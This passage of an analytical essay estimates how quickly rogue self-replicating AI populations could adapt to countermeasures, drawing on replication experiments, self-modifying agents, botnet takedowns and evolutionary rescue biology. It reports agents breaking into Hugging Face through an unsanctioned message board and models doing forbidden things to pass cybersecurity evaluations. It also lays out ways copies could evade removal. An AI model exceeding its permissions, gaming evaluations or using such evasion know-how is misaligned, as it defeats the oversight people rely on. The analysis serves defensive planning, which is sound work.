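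In the earlier example, 10,000 copies with a three-day design loop called for a net removal rate of about 3.1 a day. To achieve that, the defender would need a total removal rate of about 3.3 a day if the copies doubled every three days, and about 22 a day if they doubled every 53 minutes. Copying speed therefore makes little difference against something like Anthropic's slow replicator, but a large difference against something like Palisade's.

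In all three experiments, the obstacles stayed the same from one attempt to the next, and no defender reacted to the agents. The measured times therefore include devising and testing a change, but not the time a copy would need to notice that something is removing other copies and work out what it is. An agent that fails to log in usually gets an error message at once. When a hosting company closes an account, the copy there stops running, and the remaining copies know only that it has stopped responding. The design delay against a competent defender is thus probably longer than these experiments suggest, unless the copies prepared beforehand.

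### Behavior within a task

A model can switch tactics between steps, within seconds. But failed attempts also count toward L. If every attempt in Palisade's tests took 50 minutes, successful or not, an agent that succeeds a third of the time, like Qwen3.6-27B, would need 2.5 hours on average. One that succeeds 81% of the time would need about an hour. Both figures include the time to copy the model's weights, which a change in behavior alone would not require.

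The Toronto worm was slower because it needed hundreds of calls to the model for each machine. It succeeded in 44% of its attempts to take control of a machine. When one copy failed, others tried the same machine again, often by a different route, and these repeated attempts account for much of the worm's success. Guan and colleagues traced about two-thirds of the failures to faulty code. In those cases the worm had found the weakness and chosen a suitable approach but carried it out incorrectly. Better coding ability would prevent many of these errors, so this part of the delay is likely to shrink.

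In a further test, the worm attacked three additional machines with flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. Once it had access to the published information about those flaws, it took control in 41 of 67 attempts, or 61%. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on novelty, which the earlier argument about plasticity favored. However, the result applies to novelties that somebody has documented. If a defender keeps a new countermeasure secret, the worm's copies have no published information about it to use.

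Hardware matters more than first guessed. On Anthropic's TV boxes, the model produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, according to Saxton. At that speed, 1,000 tokens of reasoning take 43 minutes, and modest troubleshooting that needs 10,000 tokens would take about seven hours, not counting failures. Agents on TV boxes, the population that is hardest to switch off, may therefore also be among the slowest to redesign themselves.

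The population could escape this limit by keeping a few copies on better machines. In the Toronto worm, weak devices sent their queries to copies running on GPUs. One fast copy could then design the changes for thousands of slow ones, so the delay would depend on the fastest hardware the population could reach.

The best-known case of agents getting around a real barrier happened outside these experiments, in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. A person quoted in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) said that all of it happened autonomously. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the independent AI evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined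 the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

The message board is the most worrying part for a defender. The bound loses its margin for error when one copy can pass a fix to all the others, and here hundreds of agents pooled their efforts through a channel that nobody had given them for that purpose. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), on July 19 five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's own research computers and change evaluation settings. These findings support the assumption of fast sharing, but the number of agents involved doesn't show how long they took to get around a barrier after hitting it.

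Agents can also ignore restrictions without being part of a swarm. Axios reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught every model it tested sometimes trying to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations, by doing something forbidden or out of scope to reach the goal. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 12.6% of tests. The models were working on assigned tasks and their own survival was not at stake, but getting around a restriction in order to survive would take much the same skill.

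### Tools and surrounding software

The software around a model gives it tools, memory and a routine for working through a task. Changing this software doesn't change the model's weights, so it needs no training run.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the research system in which agents rewrite their own code, gives the clearest evidence of how long self-modification takes. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues introduced it in 2025, one run on SWE-bench, a test of real software problems, took about two weeks. The score rose from 20% to 50% over 80 rounds of self-modification. The run averaged about one round every four hours, with much of that time presumably spent testing the new agents.

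Its successors have mainly improved how the system decides what to change. According to *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), earlier versions based each edit on a single failed attempt. The paper's system can also compare one agent's attempts at several tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. If one agent succeeded where another failed, the difference between their attempts narrows down the likely cause. Liu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model with reliable evidence, these comparisons make each edit more likely to fix a real defect. In their experiments, edits to the software alone raised an open-weight Qwen model's score on Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises, from 50.8% to 93.3%.

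A rogue population could compare copies that disappeared with copies that survived in the same way. If all the missing copies had paid through one service and the survivors had used another, the population would soon find the cause. Such comparisons would shorten diagnosis, the most uncertain part of the loop, and would work better with more copies to compare.

*Hyperagents* (2026), another successor to the original machine, also lets agents rewrite the procedure that generates instructions for improvement. In the original machine, people wrote that procedure and tailored it to programming. Letting agents rewrite it could matter if copies had to adapt to something other than programming tests.

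Software can also change much more often than once every four hours. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its own tools while working on a software problem. Changing behavior and changing software are therefore not clearly separate, and the low end of the first guess, minutes, looks right for small changes.

Simple notes can have some of the same effect. In Anthropic's experiments, small models left notes for later copies of themselves. According to Nolan, the first generation succeeded in setting up on a device 45% of the time, and the best later generation succeeded 84% of the time. If every attempt takes equally long, that cuts the average time to a working setup by almost half, without any change to the weights. This is also the closest any of these experiments came to a population that inherits what its members learned.

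Adapting to a defender could take more or less time than these results suggest. An agent can run programming tests quickly, as often as it likes, and without the risk of exposure that comes with testing against live defenses. But the Darwin Gödel Machine was trying to become a better programmer in general, which is much harder than getting around one particular obstacle. A copy that only needed to change how it handles payments would not need 80 rounds. Given these differences, the estimated time for an agent to adapt ranges from minutes to about two weeks, somewhat wider than the first guess.

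### Fine-tuned weights

Fine-tuning can be quick if someone has already collected the training examples. Guan and colleagues cite Wei and colleagues (2026), who improved a 32-billion-parameter model by more than 40% using 8 GPU-hours, equivalent to one GPU running for eight hours or, at best, eight GPUs running for one hour. Part of the improvement came from refining prompts, and Wei and colleagues ran the process themselves, so the result does not measure how fast an AI system retrains itself in the field.

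The new weights must then reach the other copies. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in 16 minutes. Some fine-tuning methods change only a small add-on to the weights, which would take far less time to send. Distribution is therefore unlikely to be the slowest step in this loop.

Finding examples to learn from is the bigger obstacle. To train against a countermeasure, the copies need records of what it removed and what it spared, and gathering those could take days. Fine-tuning also needs more memory than running a model, so it probably isn't possible on a device like a TV box. The first guess of hours to days is reasonable, since training alone would take at least an hour, but little evidence supports it.

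A rogue population may seldom need this loop. The Toronto worm ran on an unmodified model, and Air and colleagues did not fine-tune any model for replication either. Guan and colleagues argue that the design of the surrounding software now limits such agents more than the model's ability does. If they are right, a population under pressure would make most of its gains by changing its software, which is also faster than changing the weights. Fine-tuning would matter mainly when the countermeasure targets something in the weights, such as a recognizable style.

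### Newly trained models

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that no AI system can yet design and develop its own successor without human help, but that such a system could arrive before most institutions are ready for it. It also says that Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. In September 2026 the Associated Press reported that Claude handled 26% of the company's model research and development (Huamani, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*).

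The release dates in Palisade's study show that successive versions of Claude Opus and GPT came out three to six months apart. This is only a rough guide to the pace of change, because companies work on several models at once and may not train each new version from scratch. These companies also have large staffs and data centers. A rogue population would have neither and could hardly match their pace.

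A population of agents could, however, adopt somebody else's model. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own server, without anyone suggesting it. A population could switch to a stronger open-weight model the same way soon after its release, if its machines could run the model. The switch would then take as long as the wait for a suitable release, plus perhaps an hour to download the model and set it up.

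A population of agents might be able to switch to a better model and keep the tools it had built up. When Liu and colleagues took the software that had evolved around the Qwen model and ran it with DeepSeek-V4-Pro instead, the combination scored 96.9% on Polyglot. Defenders would at least have warning of such a switch, because open-weight models are released publicly.

### Whether the delay is shrinking

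The most widely used measure of progress is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the horizon on its largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. Its January estimate, which Air and colleagues cite, was roughly every four months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

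The horizon affects L mostly through the number of attempts a model needs. A model with a longer horizon does not necessarily work faster, and a task that takes a person 27 hours might take the model one hour or ten. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of Palisade's runs, so it would need 18 attempts on average, or 15 hours at 50 minutes each. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, would need 1.2 attempts, or about an hour. By this rough estimate, the delay fell by a factor of almost 15.

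That rate of improvement can't continue on the same task. Even a model that never failed would need 50 minutes, only 12 fewer than Opus 4.6, so the best models may already be close to the shortest delay that their hardware allows against easy countermeasures. The delay can fall below 50 minutes only if the model runs faster or needs fewer steps, or if transfers and tests take less time. Guan and colleagues expect faster hardware and more efficient models to shorten the five days that their worm needed to reach half the network.

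The horizon matters more against hard countermeasures, because it determines whether the loop finishes at all. Suppose a skilled person would need a month, or about 160 working hours, to get around some countermeasure. If the 27-hour horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach 160 hours in a little over nine months, and a model would then have an even chance of succeeding. Progress against a real defender would probably be slower, because METR's 27 hours applies to tasks where the model can tell whether its answer is right. Until the horizon is long enough, the countermeasure has no useful L, since most attempts would fail however long they ran.

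The durations below are estimates for a capable agent with at least one good GPU. The confidence column rates how well each estimate would predict the delay against a defender who reacts.

| Loop | Measured or estimated delay | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior within a task | Seconds to change tactics; 30 to 60 minutes per successful copy in the tests by Air and colleagues; about five days for half of the network built by Guan and colleagues | Moderate for fixed obstacles, low for a defender who reacts |
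| Tools and surrounding software | Within a single task for small changes; about four hours per round and two weeks per run for the Darwin Gödel Machine | Low to moderate: the durations come from programming tests with quick, safe feedback |
| Fine-tuned weights | One to eight hours of training with examples at hand, possibly days to gather them | Low: people ran the process, and only part of the gain came from training |
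| Newly trained models | Three to six months between company releases; perhaps an hour to adopt a model already released | High that training is slow and still needs people; moderate for adoption |

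## How fast and how completely defenders have acted

The delay bound also depends on the removal rate k and the unreachable share f that defenders can achieve. The closest record of both is the history of self-spreading malware. People designed its variants, so its design loop was slow. If fast, strong countermeasures work against an opponent that redesigns itself, they should have worked against this slower one.

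### Containing a worm that never changes

On July 19, 2001, the Code-Red worm infected almost 360,000 servers in fourteen hours. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated similar worms to find out how quickly and how widely across the internet a defense would have to act.

Their worm guesses at random among 4.3 billion possible addresses. At ten guesses a second, an infected machine takes about 20 minutes on average to hit one of the 360,000 vulnerable ones. Infections therefore double about every 14 minutes at first. The defense's reaction time covers detecting an infection, telling every participant and switching on the block.

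Moore and colleagues compared blacklisting, which stops all traffic from each machine known to be infected, with content filtering, which stops any traffic that matches a sample of the worm. They called a defense completely effective if, with 95% certainty, it held the worm to 1% of vulnerable machines for 24 hours. Blacklisting met this standard only with a reaction time under 20 minutes, about how long an infected machine needs to find its next victim. Content filtering met it with a reaction time of up to two hours, because one sample is enough to block every copy of the worm.

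| Guesses per second | Average time to find a victim | Share of machines infected | Reaction time, blacklisting | Reaction time, filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 minutes | 1% | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
| 100 | 2 minutes | 10% | 3 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 1,000 | 12 seconds | 10% | about 18 seconds | 2 minutes |

(The 18 seconds comes from scaling the figure above it, since a worm that guesses ten times as fast leaves a tenth of the time.)

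Filtering loses its advantage over blacklisting if copies differ so much that defenders need a separate sample for each infected machine. This could happen with a worm that regularly rewrites its own code. Copies of an AI system might also differ this much, even if the system isn't designed to vary them. In the Toronto experiment, copies often attacked the same machine by different routes.

AI agents, however, have so far copied themselves more slowly than Code-Red did. The population in Palisade's simulator doubled every 53 minutes. By the same reasoning, a blacklisting system would have about 76 minutes to react, which is demanding but not unrealistic.

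All these figures are for a defense in which every uninfected machine on the internet takes part. When Moore and colleagues modeled partial coverage, they found that coverage mattered at least as much as speed. A two-hour reaction time had been fast enough to stop Code-Red with full coverage. With the same reaction time and filters around the customers of 75% of networks, the worm still reached more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines within a day. Filters at the 40 largest internet providers, which carry other networks' traffic as well as their own, held it below 5%.

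Even the 100 largest providers could not keep infections below 18% against a worm ten times as fast, however quickly they reacted. Those providers covered about 99% of the routes between vulnerable machines. An infected machine would still find a victim through the remaining 1% roughly every three hours, and each victim would then start searching for others. At that rate, infections can grow almost 3,000-fold in a day.

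The delay bound is too optimistic on this point because it treats the share that defenders cannot reach as fixed. If those survivors can still copy themselves, the population can grow back from them.

Computer scientists had already proposed something like a critical rate. According to Moore and colleagues, Kephart and White showed in 1991 that limited defenses are enough if a computer virus spreads more slowly than a certain threshold. Moore and colleagues concluded that most of those thresholds no longer apply, because worms, which don't need a person to pass them on, spread many orders of magnitude faster, while treatment is no faster than before.

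### Conficker

Unlike the simulated worms, Conficker changed after it appeared on November 21, 2008, because its author watched the defenders and released new versions. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, is detailed enough to show how quickly each side acted.

The Conficker worm spread through a flaw in Windows and built a botnet, a network of hijacked machines controlled by an operator. Every day, all the machines calculated the same new list of 250 domain names and tried to fetch instructions from them. The operator could reach the machines by registering any one of those names, so defenders had to block all 250 every day.

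Researchers easily worked out the formula and by January 2009 were registering names by hand. By then a second version had appeared with its own daily list, and one small security company was registering 500 names a day at its own expense. In early February, the companies that run .com and other common domain endings agreed to block the names themselves. When the Conficker Working Group went public on February 12, it had registered every name for the next ten days.

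Four days later, a version appeared that could receive updates without contacting any domain on the list. Another followed within about three weeks of the announcement. From April 1, this version would generate 50,000 domain names a day across more than 100 domain endings, many run by individual countries. It also let infected machines pass updates directly to one another.

This escalation took far more work from the defenders than from the author. The author lengthened the list 200-fold by rewriting part of a program, while the defenders had less than three weeks to win over registries (the operators of domain endings) in more than 100 countries. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) reports that some registries would not block a name without a court order. Even one day's delay matters when the list changes daily. Most registries cooperated, and one operator told InternetNews,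 in *Conficker*, that it had already blocked over 300,000 names. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) reports that by November 2009 the group had more than 300 member organizations and was sending lists to 110 registry operators every month. Piscitello, who worked for ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, concluded that blocking names in advance does not scale.

It also left almost no room for error. On March 10 and 17, the group failed to register two names, and more machines picked up the new version, which eventually reached nearly a million. At 500 names a day, the group would have handled about 16,000 names between its announcement and March 17, so the two it missed were roughly 0.01% of the total.

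The dates give a rough design delay for a human author. The first evasive version appeared four days after the public announcement, but the blocking had been visible since at least January 28, which would make the delay 19 days. With about five million infected machines, the delay bound would have required defenders to halve the botnet every 4 to 20 hours. They never came close to that rate, and a year after the first release, the Rendon Group estimated that five to thirteen million machines were still infected with the two oldest versions. Members of the working group called this their biggest failure.

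Their success was of another kind. The group cut most of the machines off from the author, and because the machines could not redesign themselves, the ones it cut off stayed as they were. Nearly everyone interviewed for the history considered this part of the effort successful. (The credit is uncertain, since nobody knows what the author wanted. In April 2009 the botnet spread fake antivirus software, a modest use for something so large, and some researchers thought the publicity had scared the author off.)

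This kind of success would be harder to repeat against rogue AI, because each capable copy could design its own updates. The nearest equivalent would be to cut weak devices off from the few copies on good hardware that they rely on for reasoning. The devices would stay infected but be unable to adapt, much like Conficker's machines. Defenders would also have to keep the block in place. A few months before the Conficker effort, the security firm FireEye used the same method against a botnet called Srizbi. After about two weeks FireEye could no longer afford to continue, and the operators regained control of their machines.

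### Takedowns that struck all at once

Later operations concentrated on seizing the command servers that send orders to a botnet's infected machines. Among the most thorough was the January 2021 operation against Emotet, whose operators sold other criminals access to the machines they had infected. Police forces from eight countries had worked on the case for more than two years (Schneier 2021, *Police Have Disrupted the Emotet Botnet*). They took over at least 700 servers (Paganini 2021, *Operation Reacharound*) and arrested two people. In April, a German-led operation removed the malware from the infected machines themselves, NetSec.news reports.

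The long preparation need not count against the defenders if it stays secret, because a single strike at the end can still leave the target very little time to respond. Similarly, security teams are often advised to evict an intruder in one step.

Even so, Emotet returned after ten months. Another botnet, TrickBot, installed it on machines that TrickBot already controlled, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*. TrickBot had itself survived a takedown in October 2020, when a group of companies removed 94% of its core servers, according to Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security firm Check Point. Its operators rebuilt within about four weeks, which Arete, another security firm, attributes partly to a fallback channel in the malware. Ladutska and colleagues counted more than 140,000 victims in the eleven months after the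 takedown.

So an incomplete strike on one botnet helped undo a nearly complete strike on another. By the spring of 2021, Emotet had lost its servers and most of its infected machines, but its code survived, and an allied botnet still had machines to spare. This is the dormant backup from the discussion of the delay bound, except that someone else controlled part of it. A defender who counts only the target's own copies will therefore underestimate f.

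In May 2025, an international operation against DanaBot, a program for stealing banking details, removed 300 servers and 650 domains by ZeroFox's count. ThaiCERT's *DanaBot Resurfaces After Six-Month Hiatus Despite Major Takedown Operation* (2025) reports that a new version appeared in November, with command servers rebuilt on Tor, a network that hides where a server is. The security firm Team Cymru, in *Inside DanaBot's Infrastructure*, suspects that the operators worked from Russia. If so, the operation could seize their servers and domains but had little hope of reaching the operators themselves. ZeroFox expects such groups to regroup for as long as it is profitable.

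The most recent and least encouraging case is Kimwolf, a botnet made up mostly of hijacked Android TV boxes, the same sort of hardware on which Anthropic's researchers ran a small AI model. By December 2025 it had about 1.8 million devices and had recovered from several disruptions, according to Digital Watch's *New Kimwolf Android botnet linked to a record-breaking DDoS attacks*. In March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany seized the servers of Kimwolf and three other botnets. Canadian police arrested the alleged operator in May.

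By then, a version that could withstand such a seizure had been running since February. According to CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say*, the malware finds its command server through a directory on the Ethereum blockchain. Thousands of computers keep copies of this public ledger, so authorities have no company they can order to remove the entry. If the directory lookup fails, the malware uses an address on Tor. Nobody has established whether the original operators built this version.

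The variant existed before removal began, so under the delay bound the speed of the strike made no difference to it. The operators didn't need to know the date of the raid, because police usually act against botnets by seizing their domains and servers.

Kimwolf may also be an example of competitive release. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that public disclosure of the flaw behind Kimwolf's rapid spread slowed the botnet somewhat. Several other botnets have since copied its method and now compete for the same devices. They can infect any device that Kimwolf loses unless it has been repaired.

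### Missing part of the target

Defenders often can't tell that a takedown was partial. In *Beheading Hydras* (2013), Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues re-examined three operations in which Microsoft had used court orders to seize domains. They searched historical records for other names that had pointed to the same servers as the seized names, then compared how often machines had looked up the seized names and the others.

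The domain names seized in the 2011 operation against the Kelihos botnet went inactive at once, and Nadji and colleagues judged the operation largely a success. But new variants of Kelihos emerged soon afterward. From the start, the malware had included a backup channel that let infected machines communicate without a domain.

An operation against a botnet built with the Zeus malware kit did worse. On the same servers, domain names with a bad reputation drew almost four times as many lookups as the names in the court order. The seizure also interfered with another security group's operation against the same botnet. The third operation took over 3322.org, a Chinese domain that many criminals used. There, names with known links to malware drew about 14 times as many lookups as the names Microsoft blocked. Some of these names may have belonged to unrelated criminals, so the ratios probably overstate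 what each operation missed. But they suggest that a defender can believe f is close to zero when it is more than half.

Nadji and colleagues estimated that defenders could disable 42 of 45 botnets that were active in April 2013 by seizing domain names alone. They ran the malware in a laboratory, made its servers appear to have vanished, and watched what it did next. Only three botnets could generate new names endlessly or switch to direct contact between machines. Another 17 fell back on a fixed list of spare names, which defenders could also seize.

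*Revisiting Takedowns*, Antonakakis's outline of a later discussion, is less optimistic and describes only a handful of takedowns as operational successes. The estimate of 42 may also be out of date, and one possible reason is that Kimwolf's operators have moved out of the domain name system.

The laboratory method would also reveal less about AI copies. Ordinary malware contains its backup plan in its code, so an investigator can find it by testing. A copy with a design loop might have no backup plan until it needed one, and a single test would show only one of the plans it might devise. Many tests would at least show which plans it tends to try first.

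### Patches and access

Blocking a worm gains time for patching, which removes the weakness the worm depends on, but patching has been slow. Moore and colleagues report that after Code-Red, it took sixteen days to remove the flaw from most machines, and thousands still had it six weeks later. In January 2009, more than two months after Microsoft released the patch that stops Conficker, the security firm Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows machines still lacked it.

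Attackers acted faster than defenders. The Rendon Group cites one report that in August 2008, two months before the patch, another piece of malware was already exploiting the flaw that Conficker later used. Conficker arrived 29 days after the patch. A patch also publicly reveals where the weakness was, and the Toronto worm could exploit newly published flaws once it had their details.

These patching figures are old. Automatic updates have probably shortened the wait on ordinary computers, though less so on cheap devices that nobody maintains. In a more recent case, the whole response took about eleven weeks, from January 2, 2026, when the flaw Kimwolf exploited was disclosed, to March 19, when the seizures were announced. AI agents rewriting their own software could complete five design loops in that time, even at two weeks per loop, the top of the range for such agents.

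Prevention is more useful than these numbers suggest, because it also gives defenders more time to react. In the worm model, the time an infected machine needs to find a victim is inversely proportional to the number of vulnerable machines. Halving that number before an outbreak would double Code-Red's search time from 20 to 40 minutes, which would double the time available to a blacklisting system. Patches installed in advance provide this extra time without anyone having to notice the outbreak first.

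The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave this view some support on November 24, 2026. It reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The agency said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. The finding covers only attacks that people directed and that the agency knew about. It also describes what good practice would achieve if everyone followed it, and the history of patching shows that many do not.

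Cutting off access could be much quicker than patching. A cloud company controls its own machines, and a company that sells access to an AI model controls who may use it. Neither needs the agreement of 100 registries to close an account, so closing one might take minutes. However, there is no measurement of this step in the malware cases. Most of the time in those cases was spent noticing the problem, deciding what to do and getting others to cooperate, and a provider would still have to do the first two.

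Such a cutoff also has limited reach. According to the National Cyber Security Centre, the attackers used cheap open models or bought model access from illicit resellers. No provider can switch off an open-weight model running on a stolen machine, and someone who loses a resold account can buy another. Cloud companies could remove rogue copies of an open-weight model from rented servers in their own networks, but copies on hijacked hardware would remain part of f.

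### Does the malware record count in the defenders' favor?

In a reply to a reader of his essay, Boudry called computer viruses and worms a natural experiment that has run since the 1980s, with billions of machines to attack and some programs that keep changing their own code. He expects the same outcome from rogue AI, "a permanent arms race, never a decisive victory for either side."

One objection is that the programs in this experiment did very little of the adapting. *Marked for Disruption* (2021) lists the main techniques that botnet operators use to evade defenders, including code that changes its appearance, servers that keep changing addresses, and generated domain names like Conficker's. A program can carry out each of these on its own, but people had to invent them and then invent new ones when defenders found ways to counter them.

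If that is right, the record shows how long human attackers take to adapt. Conficker's author needed between four days and three weeks, and TrickBot's operators about four weeks. DanaBot and Emotet were away for six and ten months, but their operators probably spent much of that time lying low and finding new partners, so those gaps are a weaker guide to how long the engineering took. The record does not include AI agents that can get around an easy obstacle in an hour.

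But the reply doesn't refute Boudry's point. Malware writers were intelligent designers with foresight, and they had decades to work. If design were enough to overrun the internet, they might be expected to have done it. Something must have held them back, and the important question is whether it would also hold back rogue AI.

Some of the restraints would carry over, since malware authors need a working internet to make money and rogue copies would need one to run on. Other restraints seem specific to people. Most malware authors care more about income than about spreading their programs, they fear arrest, and skilled ones are scarce. A rogue population with enough hardware could add designers by copying them, and arresting the person who released it would not stop the copies. On balance, the precedent is evidence against a quick collapse of the internet, but weaker evidence than its forty-year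 length would suggest.

This record may not encourage a defender aiming at extinction, because the target survives an arms race that has no decisive victory. Conficker outlasted the largest volunteer effort the security industry had ever organized. Emotet, TrickBot and DanaBot all returned, and a version of Kimwolf was still running months after the seizure. These populations had slow design loops, so by the delay bound they should have been the easy cases. They survived because defenders reached too few of the infected machines, could not reach the people and code behind the malware, or faced a resistant version that already existed.

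Defenders can respond faster too, and Boudry's arms race assumes that they will. Before taking down the Avalanche botnets, investigators had to sort thousands of registered domain names by hand to avoid seizing legitimate ones. *A Practical Approach for Taking Down Avalanche Botnets Under Real-World Constraints* presents a model that automates the sorting with 97.6% accuracy and would have saved 76.9% of the effort in the 2019 operation. AI should speed up such work further. It will do less for the parts of a takedown that depend on a judge signing an order or a foreign registry agreeing to help, which were the parts that Conficker's author was best placed to exploit with the worm's 50,000 domain names.

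## Does gradual pressure invite adaptation?

Conficker's defenders extended their blocking in stages, and the worm's author responded with new versions. Rescue theory suggests that the staging itself was a mistake, because gradual pressure, meaning countermeasures that tighten in steps the target can survive, produces a target that can withstand all of them.

The argument against gradual pressure is that a target adapts because it is under pressure, and slower pressure leaves it with more survivors and more time to adapt. Small steps also open routes to resistance that one large step would close. On this view, defenders should strike once, as hard as they can.

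Doctors have given similar advice for about a century. *Aggressive Chemotherapy and the Selection of Drug Resistant Pathogens* quotes Alexander Fleming's 1945 Nobel lecture, "if you use penicillin, use enough", and describes this as still the standard thinking. Most of the biological evidence supports this advice, with some exceptions, but a target that designs its own changes is a harder case.

### Evidence from bacteria and yeast

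The claim about survivors is the easiest to test. Ramsayer, Kaltz and Hochberg (2013), in *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient*, grew bacteria in small wells and in wells with 7.5 times the volume, then added the antibiotic streptomycin. Only 3 of the 47 small populations survived, compared with 25 of the 48 large ones. Under the rescue formula, a 6% survival rate in small populations implies a rate of about 39% in populations 7.5 times as large. The observed rate was 52%, which is compatible with the formula because the 6% estimate is based on only three surviving populations.

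The same experiment gave no evidence that higher doses work better. Populations survived about equally often at every dose from 30 to 100 micrograms per milliliter, probably because the resistant mutants could grow even at 200.

In 2013 Haley Lindsey, Benjamin Kerr and colleagues examined whether increasing pressure in small steps opens new routes to adaptation. Macmillan's *Apply What You've Learned*, a textbook exercise based on their paper, describes how they repeatedly moved 1,255 populations of *E. coli* into fresh medium while raising the concentration of the antibiotic rifampicin. All three treatments ended at the same concentration. "Sudden" populations reached it right after their first transfer, "moderate" ones halfway through the experiment and "gradual" ones only at the end. Populations were more likely to survive when the concentration rose slowly.

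Survival rates alone can't show that gradual pressure opened a new route to resistance, since a slow rise in dose also keeps more bacteria alive for longer. The mutations are better evidence. According to the University of Washington, where the team worked, survivors of the moderate and gradual treatments carried multiple mutations in genes known to protect against the drug. The researchers used genetic engineering to test each mutation separately. Some helped only at low doses, but they made it easier for the lineage to gain a further mutation that could save it at the highest dose. A population exposed to the full dose at once couldn't evolve in these two steps, so it could survive only through a single mutation that was strong enough.

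It is less clear how often such paths matter. Jahn, Munck and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Laboratory Evolution of Antibiotic Resistance Using Different Selection Regimes*, raised the doses of three other antibiotics by 25%, 50% or 100% a day. They also kept some lineages at the highest dose that still allowed growth. The key resistance mutations appeared under every regime. But even the fastest schedule took until the fourth day to reach a dose that stops ordinary *E. coli*, so the experiment compared small steps with larger ones and did not test a single jump to such a dose. Lineages from the mild regimes also grew faster than those from the harshest one, whatever their level of resistance, which is a concern for a defender who prefers to go slowly.

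Graham Bell and Andrew Gonzalez tested whether mild stress prepares a population for severe stress. McGill University's *Evolution to the rescue* (2011) describes how they used a robot to track more than 2,000 populations of baker's yeast as salt levels rose at one of three rates, then jumped abruptly. Some populations were isolated, while others exchanged members with their neighbors or with the whole group. Populations that had experienced a slow rise and modest contact with others adapted within 50 to 100 generations to conditions that would have wiped out their ancestors.

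Contact with a population that had already experienced the stress also made a yeast population much more likely to survive a sudden, severe change. This suggests that uneven enforcement is risky for defenders. If one hosting company introduces a mild version of a countermeasure, copies of the AI elsewhere can benefit from the experience, and for software a message is enough contact.

Pressure can have this effect even when nobody intends it. Kerr suggested that traces of antibiotics in industrial and farm runoff might be preparing bacteria to resist high doses. However, exposure to one stress does not reliably prepare a population for a different one. The review by Uecker and colleagues cites experiments in which earlier exposure sped up adaptation to a new stress and others in which it slowed adaptation or made rescue less likely.

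The same review reports that slower or smaller changes favored rescue in viruses, protists, bacteria, yeast and algae. In the earliest example, from 1887, Dallinger had to warm his protists slowly to keep them from dying out.

### When speed or force backfires

Slow change can hinder adaptation in a population that already contains the variants it needs, because the variants best suited to the final, most extreme conditions can disappear by chance before those conditions arrive. Guzella, Dey and colleagues (2018) studied this in nematode worms in *Slower environmental change hinders adaptation from standing genetic variation*. A defender should not count on the same loss in software, because a rogue AI population could keep its unused versions in storage.

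Competition causes a more important exception. Uecker, Otto and Hermisson (2014), in *Evolutionary Rescue in Structured Populations*, modeled a habitat divided into patches that degrade one after another. A slow sequence usually made rescue more likely, but under some conditions rescue was more likely when every patch degraded at once. While some patches are still intact, ordinary individuals keep migrating from them into the degraded ones. These migrants can't sustain themselves there, but they compete with the rare mutants that could. Degrading every patch at once stops the arrival of these competitors.

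This reversal requires strong competition, frequent movement between patches, and mutants that did almost as well as the ordinary type beforehand. In one two-patch example, the mutants had 99% of normal fitness, and the reversal appeared only when roughly 80% or more of all offspring moved each generation. Uecker, Otto and Hermisson call the range of conditions restricted.

Rogue copies might meet two of these conditions, since they can move easily and carry unused code at almost no disadvantage. Strong competition is more doubtful, because ordinary copies would have to take up machines that resistant copies need, and copies that work together could hand those machines over. A slow sweep from one provider to the next would also warn copies it had not yet reached. The exception is therefore a poor reason to sweep slowly.

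Competition also complicates the advice to strike hard. Day and Read (2016), in *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?*, weigh competitive release against the main benefit of a higher dose, which is giving ordinary microbes less time to produce resistant mutants.

Some strains are so resistant that no dose a patient can tolerate would suppress them. Such a strain is unlikely to take over without treatment, because ordinary microbes hold it back. It is also unlikely to take over at a dose high enough to kill everything, though no patient could tolerate it. The risk therefore peaks somewhere between. Against such a strain, the best choice is always either the smallest effective dose or the largest tolerable one, depending on where the peak lies.

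Experiments on malaria in mice show how much resistant parasites can gain when treatment kills their competitors. In *The impact of within-host ecology on the fitness of a drug-resistant parasite*, treatment let them expand as much as 500-fold within an animal and made them at least 100 times as likely to spread to another. *Rapid Response to Selection, Competitive Release and Increased Transmission Potential* found the highest densities of drug-selected parasites in the mice that received the strongest treatment.

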